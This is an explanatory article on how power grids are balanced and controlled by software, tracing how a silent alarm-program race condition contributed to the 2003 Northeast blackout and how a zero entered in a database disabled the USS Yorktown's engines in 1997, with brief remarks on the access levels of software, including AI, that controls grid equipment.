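# Software faults and cyberattacks in power grids, and the safety of AI that controls power equipment

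## How a power grid stays up and what software does in it

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local distribution lines that supplies a region with electricity. The large conventional generators in a grid are locked together electrically and turn in step, so engineers describe the grid as a single machine. North America has four such grids, called interconnections, with more than 600,000 miles of transmission line in total, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a handbook by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator.

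People run the grid through software. The computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT. On a grid, OT measures currents and voltages, warns operators, calculates risks, and opens or closes switches. An AI system that takes over part of this work is subject to the same physical limits and relies on the same measurements.

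### Balance, frequency and voltage

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so at every moment generators must supply what customers use plus what is lost on the way. Batteries can now help keep this balance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, reported in 2025 that batteries in Texas had at times supplied up to 100% of the capacity used for fine adjustments of frequency. The American Public Power Association reported in June 2026 that storage was still growing about as fast as solar. Supply and demand must still match on a grid with batteries, because a battery acts as a generator while it discharges and as a customer while it charges.

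Frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators make up the difference from their own momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If generation exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. In an example from FERC, the failure of a large generator in Kentucky makes the frequency dip from Miami to Toronto.

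A standard formula gives the speed of the fall in the first moments:

rate of change = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost generation and S the capacity of the generators still running. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the rotating masses could supply S from their stored energy alone. In a grid with 100,000 MW of running generators and an H of 5 seconds, losing 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.06 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would fall from 60 Hz to 59.4 Hz in ten seconds. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast.

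When the frequency falls, a governor on each conventional generator senses the drop in shaft speed and admits more steam or water. A central program then adjusts the output of many power stations together. Both responses need spare capacity, and operators base its size on the largest single loss of supply they expect, as ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025) explains. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied, which engineers call load shedding.

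Voltage is a more local matter and depends on reactive power. Motors, transformers and power lines need electric and magnetic fields to work. Reactive power flows back and forth to build up those fields and does no net work. FERC borrows an analogy of three people rolling a ball across a slope. Two push it towards its destination, and the third keeps it from rolling downhill. Reactive power is like the third person's effort, which doesn't move the ball closer to its destination but is needed for it to get there.

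Reactive power also uses some of a line's capacity. Real power P and reactive power Q combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so the total load on a line is √(P² + Q²). If a line can carry 500 units in total and is carrying 300 units of reactive power, it can carry only 400 units of real power.

Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so equipment near where it is needed must supply it. A shortage lowers the voltage, which can worsen the shortage because capacitor banks, a common source of reactive power, deliver less as voltage drops. At 90% of normal voltage, they supply only 81% of their rated output. In the worst case, the voltage collapses. When demand is low, the voltage can rise too high because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a Pacific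 Northwest National Laboratory study of control rooms, warns that a voltage more than 10% above normal quickly degrades the insulation of motors and transformers. NERC's *Reliability Principles* therefore call for balancing both real and reactive power.

### From a substation to the control room and back

At a substation, instrument transformers scale a line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. A small computer called a remote terminal unit turns the signals into numbers and transmits them, along with the position of each circuit breaker, the heavy switch that connects or disconnects a line.

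SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings measurements from substations into the control room and carries commands back. Even a fairly small operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Control centres also pass data to their neighbours, every 2 to 4 seconds according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

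SCADA feeds the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that displays the grid's condition, raises alarms and analyses risks. One of its programs works out from the breaker positions which lines are in service. Another, the state estimator, computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. In the usual method it looks for the set of voltages x that makes this sum as small as possible:

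Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading that a model of the grid predicts for that meter, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. For example, three equally accurate meters at a junction read 300 MW flowing in, and 180 and 118 MW flowing out. Inflow must equal outflow, so at least one reading is wrong. The best fit spreads the 2 MW difference evenly across the three readings, giving 299.3 MW in, and 180.7 and 118.7 MW out, to within rounding. If the last meter had read 28 MW instead, the 92 MW mismatch would reveal a bad reading, but more meters would be needed to tell which of the three was wrong.

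The method assumes that the list of lines in service is correct. If a line has tripped but the model still includes it, the real flows don't match the model, and the program may find no solution.

The EMS can use a good estimate to run a contingency analysis, which removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from the model and calculates what would happen to the rest. A single run for the western interconnection can cover more than 9,000 such losses, according to Anderson and colleagues. NERC's standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities do one every five minutes.

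Operators can't watch thousands of numbers at once, so they depend on alarms. A status alarm goes off when a device changes position, such as when a breaker opens. A limit alarm goes off when a measured value crosses a set limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compared these to the "door open" and low-fuel warnings in a car.

Commands travel in the opposite direction, from the control room to the equipment. An operator selects a breaker on the screen and orders it to open. SCADA carries the order to the remote terminal unit, which triggers the breaker's mechanism, and within seconds the display shows the breaker as open. That confirmation travels over the same equipment as the original measurement, so one fault there can corrupt both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Some equipment has no remote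 control, so a crew has to drive out and turn a crank.

### What acts by itself and what waits for a person

Protective relays automatically disconnect equipment when current, voltage or frequency leaves set limits. A relay acts without waiting for outside instructions. It takes its own measurements on the spot, runs on the substation's batteries and signals the breaker directly. Many relays reconnect the line after a short delay in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, they disconnect the line again and leave it off. Backup relays wait slightly longer and, if the fault is still present, disconnect a larger part of the grid.

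| Time after a disturbance | Response | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Spinning machines release energy and slow the change in frequency | Physics alone |
| Fractions of a second | Relays open breakers, and governors begin to adjust generators | Automatic devices at the equipment |
| Seconds to minutes | A central program sends new output targets to power stations | Automatic software in the control room |
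| Minutes, up to about 30 | Operators shift generation, switch equipment or disconnect customers | People |
| Hours | Operators schedule maintenance, exchanges with neighbours and reserves | People |

Human operators still take most control actions, as Anderson and colleagues observe, and much of the coordination happens by telephone. Operators have 15 minutes to respond to the most dangerous violations, those that could set off a wide blackout. That is enough time for a careful decision, but a disturbance can be over in a few seconds, so people protect a grid mainly by what they do beforehand.

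### The N-1 rule and three transmission lines

Power divides among all available paths, with more on those that oppose the current less, so an operator cannot choose its route. When a line is disconnected, its share moves to the others immediately. Current heats a line, making the metal expand and the line sag towards whatever is beneath it. Each line therefore has a rating, the most power it may carry, often with a higher value for short emergencies.

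Suppose three identical lines, each rated 400 MW, bring 750 MW to a city, so each carries 250 MW. One line touches a tree, and its relay disconnects it. The other two now carry 375 MW each, which is within their rating. If a second line fails, the last one has to carry 750 MW, 88% above its rating, so its relay disconnects it too and the city loses all 750 MW. If weaker lines also led to the city, the power would shift onto them, and they could disconnect in turn. A chain of disconnections like this, in which each one overloads or disturbs what remains, is called a cascade, and it can happen even when every relay works correctly.

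The defence is the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of any single element without further failures. For n identical lines with rating R, the transfer may not exceed (n − 1) × R. With three lines rated at 400 MW each, the limit is 800 MW, so a transfer of 750 MW complies. If one line is lost, the limit falls to 400 MW and the transfer is 350 MW too high. Each surviving line then carries 375 MW, which is below its rating, so no limit alarm sounds. The operators have to learn of the danger from a status alarm, a contingency analysis that includes the lost line, or a phone call.

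To comply again, the operators must reduce the transfer to 400 MW. They can start generators in the city and turn down those outside it. If the city has only 200 MW in reserve, they must deliberately cut off 150 MW of customers to rule out a total blackout. NERC's policy in 2003 allowed at most 30 minutes for the recovery, and FERC gave the same figure in 2024. The operators can't do any of this if they don't know that the first line is out of service, as happened in Ohio in August 2003 before a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people.

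Simple addition only approximates how power shifts between lines in a real network. Anderson and colleagues describe a training simulation in which one of three parallel lines is out and the other two each run at about 70% of their limit. An operator adding the two loads would estimate that losing another line would put the last one at 140%. The contingency analysis gave 134.8%, presumably because some of the power would flow along other paths. The estimate was accurate enough to act on, but making it required knowing that one line was already out.

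It is less certain how much protection exists beyond N-1. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote in 2004 that "a few" areas could withstand two simultaneous losses. FERC writes "most" in a nearly identical passage. Neither gives a count, so it is hard to tell whether practice changed or only the wording.

### How software contributes to a failure

Software can give operators a wrong picture of the grid. In the example, the operators see three healthy lines when there are only two, so they leave the transfer at 750 MW. The error does no harm until another line fails. Operators lose an accurate view of the grid fairly often, usually without harm. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reported losses of EMS functions in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The typical outage lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation,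 lines or customers. The decline is weak evidence of improvement, since a standard that took effect in April 2019 apparently led utilities to report fewer partial failures. An hour is also twice the time that operators have to restore N-1 security. The outages did no greater harm partly because a second failure seldom occurred within that hour.

Software can also issue a wrong command and open a breaker on a healthy line. The city survives this if all three lines are in service, but not if only two are. Something close to the second case happened on 2 July 1996, when a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and a relay wrongly disconnected a parallel line too. According to FERC, the disturbance affected 2 million people. Similar conditions returned the next day, but as the voltage around Boise began to collapse, an operator disconnected customers, which kept the system from breaking up. NERC remains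 concerned about relay errors because a single one can make an event much worse. It tracks them as a percentage of all protection system operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains.

The hardest failures to find in advance are those in which a device acts as set, but in a situation that the people who chose its settings did not foresee. The northeastern blackout of 1965, which affected 30 million people, began when a relay with an incorrect setting disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ontario. That relay predated digital control, but a number stored in a modern device can be wrong in the same way. The device will still pass a test of whether it follows its settings, so only testing the settings against the grid's possible conditions would reveal the error. When thousands of devices share a setting, they can all act at once, and FERC warns that solar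 units and similar sources are at greater risk of disconnecting in large numbers after a single fault.

Each of these failures can be accidental or deliberate. An intruder can keep operators from seeing the state of the grid, send a false command or alter a setting. FERC's *Grid Reliability and the Role of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* treats equipment failures and cyberattacks as separate kinds of disturbance, and the arithmetic of N-1 gives a good reason to do so. If each line has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that two particular lines both fail in that hour is one in a million. Accidental failures are not fully independent, because one hot afternoon makes every line sag. In an attack, independence can't be assumed at all, since access that opens one breaker may well open the next. Control systems used to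 stand alone, but many now have some electronic path to the outside world.

### Reading, advising and writing

What a program can do to a grid depends first on its access. A program with read access receives measurements and displays or summarises them. An advisory program also recommends actions, such as turning down particular generators, but a person has to carry them out. Write access is the ability to change the state or settings of equipment. Relays and the central program that adjusts power stations have it, and operators have it through SCADA.

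Software that can only read grid data is safer than software that can also send commands, but it can still cause harm. A display that wrongly shows three lines in service can lead to the city losing power, even though the display sends no commands. Software that advises operators carries a similar risk, because its advice can be no better than the model behind it. Standard contingency analysis compares the grid before a loss with the grid after it has settled. Anderson and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes the grid stays stable between those two states, and that it generally treats equipment that would trip because of the loss as still in service. An operator who follows advice based on this analysis may cause a cascade that it failed to predict.

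Write access also differs in how much equipment it reaches and how soon a change takes effect. A relay can open only the breakers wired to it. The program that adjusts power stations can change their output but cannot disconnect a line. A changed relay setting may have no effect for months, until the relay has to respond to a fault. An operator's console reaches every remotely controlled breaker in the territory, so software with the same access could open all three lines to the city within seconds. The N-1 rule covers the loss of only one line.

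## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the alarm software that failed silently

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, northern Ohio lost three high-voltage transmission lines in 36 minutes because they had touched trees, not because anyone had attacked the grid. The operators responsible for the lines didn't know about the losses, because the alarm program in their control room had stopped working without any sign. Within about half an hour of the third loss, a cascade had blacked out parts of eight US states and Ontario.

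The affected area had an estimated 50 million inhabitants and had been using 61,800 MW. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. These figures and the clock times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up the next day. Many recording devices on the grid did not share a common clock, so investigators had to work out the order of events from thousands of records. More than 100 volunteers took part, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

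The day had been hot but not exceptional. Demand in the Ohio territory of FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of events, peaked at 12,165 MW, well below its record of 13,299 MW. Investigators found through modelling that at 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 single equipment failures. The margin was thin around Cleveland and Akron, where reactive power reserves barely exceeded what the Perry nuclear plant alone could supply. But the grid met the N-1 rule until the first of the three lines failed.

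### The regional coordinator's state estimator

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), a regional coordinator, oversaw FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas. MISO's state estimator and contingency analysis should have revealed dangers that a single company missed. Both were effectively out of use from about 12:15 to 16:04.

The trouble started when a line in Indiana went out of service at 12:12. MISO had not yet linked that line's status to the state estimator, so the model still included the line and its solution had a large error. An analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute cycle to work on the problem, corrected the line's status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the cycle back on.

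Nobody noticed until about 14:40. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and gone out of service at 14:02, but the model still included that line too. MISO did not monitor it because it was in the territory of PJM, the neighbouring coordinator. At 15:08 a MISO engineer guessed the cause, took Stuart-Atlanta out of the model and got a valid solution. Control room operators checked their outage schedule and replied that the line was in service, so the engineer put it back in the model, and the program failed again. A phone call to PJM at about 15:29 finally confirmed that the line was out. Contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41, and both programs were back on their automatic cycle two minutes before the cascade began.

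The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line kept MISO from calculating which of FirstEnergy's lines would overload next, though it had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy.

### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland, shut down while its operator was trying to raise its reactive power output. FirstEnergy replaced the lost power with imports, which added to the load on the lines into the city. The company did not run a contingency analysis to see what another loss would do, and it did not routinely run one after such events.

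The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. Within about ten minutes, several substation terminals also stopped working, which the company attributed to a backlog of data. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. The EMS moved the server's programs to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. The paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last measured value. Two people mentioned "flatlining" in a call at 15:01, but the Task Force found no sign that any operator reported the flat lines on the charts.

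Each server failure automatically paged the company's IT staff. They restarted the first server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. The IT staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the operators didn't know about the repairs. One operator's log puts the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written the entry later and apparently didn't mention the problem to colleagues or IT staff at the time.

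Most of the EMS kept working. It collected accurate measurements and passed them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's operators could have followed the state of the grid, though slowly, by opening one display after another. They had no reason to do this while they believed an alarm would sound if anything changed.

### Three lines and many phone calls

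| Time | 345-kilovolt line | Load when it opened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Over 120% of its rating | A relay responded to the overload as if to a distant short circuit |

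The main problem was that the trees had grown too tall, not that the lines had overheated and sagged. The table shows that Harding-Chamberlin was at 44% of its rating, and at that load it would not have sagged excessively even in still air. Investigators found burn marks and felled trunks at the fault locations, and a crew trimming trees nearby saw the Hanna-Juniper line touch a tree. FirstEnergy cleared trees from its lines every five years, which was standard in the industry, but the investigators concluded that the industry standard was inadequate.

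Others noticed the line failures and called FirstEnergy. At 14:27, the Star-South Canton line between FirstEnergy's territory and AEP's opened briefly and reconnected automatically. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had opened, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that without any alarms there was no sign of a problem. Because FirstEnergy had no alarm, AEP's staff decided a minute later to treat correct readings from their own equipment as a "fluke".

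From 15:35 the control room received calls in quick succession. A power station reported voltage spikes, and another of FirstEnergy's control centres asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant. At 15:36 MISO called about what would happen if the Hanna-Juniper line failed, although it had failed four minutes earlier. The tree crew's report reached the control room at 15:45, but it named the wrong line, and the operator's screen showed that line carrying power as usual. The Perry operator called three times, and at 15:46 warned that "We ain't going to be here much longer".

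The operators' reasoning would have been sound if the alarms had been working. Suppose a neighbour's call makes it 50 times more likely that a line is out, but a working alarm program misses only one outage in 1,000. The silence of the alarms then outweighs the call by 20 to 1. If the program is dead, its silence is not evidence, and the operators should believe the call. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers", but the control room still suspected that the main fault was elsewhere. At 15:56 PJM called to say that Sammis-Star was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. This may be because FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency, while PJM rated it at 1,076.

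If one person had heard all the calls, they might have realized what was happening. But FirstEnergy's operators sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no wall map of the grid that would have shown several lines out at once.

### Sammis-Star and the cascade

After three 345-kilovolt lines failed, their load moved to the weaker 138-kilovolt network, whose lines overheated and sagged. Sixteen of them failed, starting at 15:39, and customers in and around Akron with about 600 MW of demand lost power. At 16:05:55 the Dale-West Canton line, which had been carrying as much as 180% of its normal rating, sagged into a tree. Its load shifted to the Sammis-Star line, which disconnected two seconds later.

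Sammis-Star had not touched anything. Its relay divided voltage by current to judge whether there was a short circuit, since a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current:

Z = V / I

The investigators reported that the voltage at one end of the line was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating, which puts Z at about 76% of its value at normal voltage and full rated current (0.908 / 1.2). The relay had a slow, far-reaching setting, called zone 3, meant as a backup against short circuits well beyond the end of the line. A fault that far away lowers Z only moderately, so the relay, though working as intended, could not distinguish such a fault from a severe overload.

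Northern Ohio now had no 345-kilovolt path from the south-east. Two more Ohio lines opened at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. Zone 3 relays were involved in both, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's territory jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. From 16:10:36, lines opened across Michigan and western Ohio within seconds of one another. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit then surged the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, until relays cut that path as well. The north-east was now separated from the rest of the eastern interconnection, with too little generation to meet its demand, and it broke into smaller islands. Most of New England kept power because its generation and demand came back into balance. The cascade was over by about 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star opened.

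### The fault in GE's XA/21

FirstEnergy had used General Electric's XA/21 as its EMS since 1995. It had last updated the system substantially in 1998 and had already decided to replace it. The Task Force found no evidence that a worm or an attacker had played any part in the blackout. Many people had suspected Blaster, an internet worm that had begun to spread three days earlier, and a group linked to al-Qaeda had claimed responsibility.

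Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, described the GE engineers' explanation in *Tracking the Blackout bug*, which the technology news site The Register published in the week of the Task Force's final report. The alarm program, about a million lines of C and C++, contained a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which two processes (programs running at the same time) carry out their steps. Normally, while one process changes shared data, the others wait. A coding mistake in one of XA/21's processes let two of them write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

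Unum did not describe the data structure, but a collision can cause a loop in, for example, a simple chain of records where each record holds the location of the next.

1. Processes A and B both check the chain and find that alarm 7 is missing from it.
2. A puts alarm 7 at the front. It points alarm 7 to the old first record, alarm 5, and marks alarm 7 as the new first record.
3. B has already done its check, so it carries out the same steps. It points alarm 7 to the current first record, which is now alarm 7 itself.
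4. A program that reads the chain goes from alarm 7 to alarm 7 and never reaches the end.

If B had checked the chain after A finished, it would have found alarm 7 in place and done nothing. The collision requires B to check in the interval just before A finishes, which lasted milliseconds in XA/21.

A loop of this kind produces no error message because it only repeats permitted steps. An operating system stops a program that tries something forbidden, such as using another program's memory, but a looping program just looks busy from outside. That would also explain why the diagnostics at 15:08, which checked that the program was running, found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, new measurements piled up until they overflowed the space reserved for them.

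The backup server could protect against a hardware failure, but the fault was in the alarm program and its data, which the EMS transferred to the backup with the program still stuck. The IT staff restarted one server, but that didn't clear the fault either, presumably because some of the corrupted data survived on machines that were still running. The alarms worked again early on 15 August, only after a "cold" restart, which shuts down every computer in the system together. The IT staff and operators had discussed a cold restart after 15:42 but decided against it because it would have disabled the rest of the EMS for an unknown time while the grid was in danger.

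GE's team needed about eight weeks to find the mistake. The engineers reproduced the failure in a Florida laboratory by feeding the software alarms and adding delays to its code, which lengthened the interval in which the two processes could collide. GE then sent a fix to all of its XA/21 customers, more than 100 utilities.

Unum doubted that more testing would have caught the bug, since XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. When an event has not occurred in N hours, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/N, which here is one failure per million hours. A hundred systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so the record was still compatible with nearly one such failure a year among them.

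Experts disagreed about the lesson. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told The Register that code this complex will always contain faults that tests miss. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for ignoring a large body of research on building robust systems. Both may be right about the bug, since testing seldom finds a collision that careful design can prevent. But FirstEnergy could have avoided a silent failure even with imperfect software. The Task Force pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, and FirstEnergy's had no such function. A separate device that regularly sent a test event and checked for an alarm would have exposed the fault within minutes, whatever its cause.

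### Did a software bug cause the blackout?

The Task Force named four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to voltage problems, and FirstEnergy ran it with unsuitable voltage limits.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its grid was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy did not keep trees away from its lines.
- The organisations that oversaw the interconnected grid did not give effective support in real time.

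The alarm failure belongs to the second group, but the detailed list doesn't include the bug. It lists the lack of contingency analysis, backup tools, and procedures for checking the alarms and telling operators about repairs. The bug is missing partly because the investigators tied the word "cause" to organisations with a duty to prevent things from going wrong, which excludes software. Elsewhere in the same report, they ranked the computer failures and the tree contacts together as the most important causes. A better test is to ask what would have happened without each of them.

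All three 345-kilovolt lines were carrying less than their emergency ratings when they opened, so they would very probably have stayed in service if the trees had been kept clear of them. The alarms would still have failed, but the failure would have been harmless. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way, and no blackout had followed.

It is harder to say what working alarms would have changed. They would have confirmed AEP's first call at 14:32. At 15:05:41 they would have reported the loss of Harding-Chamberlin, 36 minutes before an operator told the IT staff that something was wrong. That loss left the grid in violation of the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore compliance. Hanna-Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin. Operators who took the full 30 minutes would have been too late to prepare for that second loss, but they would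 have had another half hour before Sammis-Star opened.

Most of the usual remedies would not have worked. The investigators doubted that FirstEnergy could have restored the lost lines with trees still in the way. Shifting generation between power stations could not have removed the overloads on its own. AEP and PJM were preparing to cancel 350 MW of scheduled power transfers when Star-South Canton failed, but later analysis showed that this would hardly have relieved the line. The remaining option was to disconnect customers. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, 22% of the area's demand, before 16:05:57 would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star from 120% to 101% of its rating and prevented the wider blackout.

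The investigators were less consistent about the deadline. One passage treated any time before Sammis-Star opened as early enough, while another said that by 15:46 it might already have been too late. The calculation shows what the grid needed but not how fast FirstEnergy could have provided it. The company had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers remotely, so its plans relied on sending out crews.

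The operators also might not have acted on an alarm if they had received one. Their alarms were working when Eastlake 5 shut down at 13:31, but they did not run a contingency analysis. MISO received a signal that breakers on Harding-Chamberlin had opened, but its system didn't connect the breakers to a line, and its staff discovered the loss only that evening. By 15:45 FirstEnergy's shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. In the remaining 20 minutes, the control room neither declared an emergency nor disconnected any customers. None of its operators had trained for an emergency on a simulator.

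On this evidence, the bug made the blackout more likely but was not enough to cause it on its own. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators an hour to act, but they could have prevented the cascade only if they had been willing and able to black out part of two cities based on a calculation they did not usually run. A notice that the alarms had failed might have helped nearly as much as working alarms, because the measurements were still arriving. The operators could have read them directly, sent staff to the substations and believed the people who called them.

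### What followed

The Task Force made 46 recommendations: 14 on institutions, 17 supporting measures NERC had already adopted, 13 on physical and computer security, and two on Canadian nuclear plants. Several dealt with the events in the control room. NERC ordered FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes and to run a contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes. The Task Force wanted IT staff to stop changing monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent, independent experts to test every EMS each year, and control rooms to have map displays whose data did not pass through the EMS. It also asked lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines, since an operator who fears being sued may wait too long.

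The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory. NERC was a voluntary body in 2003. It identified seven violations of its policies from the day of the blackout, four by FirstEnergy and three by MISO and PJM, but could not fine anyone. The Task Force noted that investigators of earlier blackouts had found strikingly similar causes and that the industry had not carried out enough of their advice. Congress provided for binding standards with penalties in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007. NERC now writes and enforces the standards, as Robb (2026) testified on its behalf.

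NERC counted 220 losses of EMS functions from 2018 to 2020, or about one every five days across the continent. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators went 88 minutes between the last valid alarm and the call to the IT staff, not much longer than the typical loss in that count. The 2003 failure was unusual because nobody in charge of the grid knew about it and lines were failing at the same time. Switching to a backup also still causes trouble. *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), NERC's June notice to the industry, includes a "SCADA Failover Event" as one of its two subjects.

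Even though no customers were cut off in 220 losses, the true risk could be as high as one in 73 under the 3/N rule. At the 2020 rate of losses, that would mean a harmful one about every 15 months. The count may also be incomplete because a utility can report only the failures it notices. An alarm program that stops on a quiet afternoon and recovers at the next restart may never be counted.

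## Military systems: the USS Yorktown, blackout drills on bases and the network outages of November 2026

On 21 September 1997, the cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes during manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia, after a sailor entered a zero in a database. Warships generate their own electricity, so a blackout on land cannot stop them.

The Yorktown was the test ship for Smart Ship, a US Navy programme to run ships with fewer sailors by using commercial computers. The Yorktown's crew had shrunk from about 350 to 307, and sailors could drive the ship from almost anywhere on board. The Standard Monitoring Control System, a program from the Canadian company CAE, monitored and controlled the engines, fuel and electrical equipment through 27 terminals on one local network.

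The failure began when the system did not show that a fuel valve was closed, the Yorktown's captain, Eric Sweigard, explained in Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN*. A petty officer tried to correct this by calibrating the valve by hand and typed a zero into one field. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* summarised a memorandum written a month later by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships. Giffin wrote that the computers could not divide by zero, the database overflowed, and every console and terminal on the network crashed.

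Giffin did not give the formula, but calibration often involves a division. A computer might convert a sensor's signal into a valve position like this:

position = (signal − signal when closed) / range

If the signal is 4 when the valve is closed and the range is 16, a signal of 12 means that the valve is half open, because (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. If someone enters 0 as the range, the program has to divide by zero, which has no answer. A program often stops when this happens, unless its programmers have written instructions for the case.

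The whole network failed because its 27 terminals shared the database, so the same bad value reached all of them. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who had serviced automated controls on Navy ships for 26 years, said that the computers had failed one after another and that the software did little to contain an error. Having many terminals protected the ship if one of them broke, but not if an error in the shared data disabled them all.

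It also explains why, according to a petty officer on the ship, changing the zero to any other number brought everything back. A terminal restarted without that change would presumably have read the zero again, much as FirstEnergy's backup server took over a stuck alarm program in 2003.

### Operator, prototype or design

Navy officials called the crash human error, and Sweigard said that the petty officer had been "playing with the data", but the petty officer was trying to fix a reading that really was wrong. Human error explains how the zero got into the database, but not why it disabled the ship's engines. The Navy responded by training the system's managers to bypass a bad field and change its value, which shortens the recovery but doesn't prevent the crash.

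Richard Rushton, who had commanded the Yorktown until June 1997, gave a different explanation in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash*. The ship had a prototype of the control system, and its engineers had deliberately left out the usual checks on data fields until the wiring was complete. CAE had finished the job in eight months, when it typically took three years. Roger Baker, a marketing manager at the company, said the Yorktown had gone to sea without the formal testing and certification that CAE's products normally received. The ship also had a maintenance terminal that let the crew make adjustments, which CAE would not normally have supplied. The company said newer versions of the program could handle a zero.

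The Navy's reviews did not catch the weakness. An operational assessment in March 1997 found no major deficiencies. On 19 September, two days before the crash, the Atlantic Fleet's surface force reported that the ship met all its mission requirements. On 17 October, the fleet's commander approved the project's final report, which did not mention the crash.

DiGiorgio blamed the design, particularly the Windows NT operating system. Ron Redman, an engineer in the Navy office responsible for this class of ship, agreed that NT had caused shutdowns on the Yorktown and said he would have preferred Unix. Baker replied that NT had played no part in this crash. It ran the operators' screens, while the control code underneath was essentially what CAE had written in 1993. His denial is somewhat credible because ruling out NT casts suspicion on CAE's own software. Redman's other examples show that NT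 was unreliable on the ship, but not that it caused this failure.

DiGiorgio's complaint about containing errors applies to any operating system. A check on the data field would have rejected the zero, but such a check catches only the values that its programmers thought to forbid. Software that kept bad values from spreading would have limited the damage even from values they had not anticipated. Redman said that later Smart Ships would have redundant systems, which the Yorktown lacked. A way to run the engines without the network would have helped, unlike a backup that read the same database.

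The two sides also disagree about how the ship got home. Route Fifty reported DiGiorgio's claim that tugs had to bring it into Norfolk, where repairs took two days, and that it had needed towing after other failures too. Fleet officials denied that the ship was towed in September 1997. Sweigard said the crew restored the network in about two hours while the ship sailed to Norfolk under its own power. The dispute affects judgments of how quickly the crew recovered, but both sides agree that bad data stopped the engines at sea.

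### Why military bases depend on the public grid

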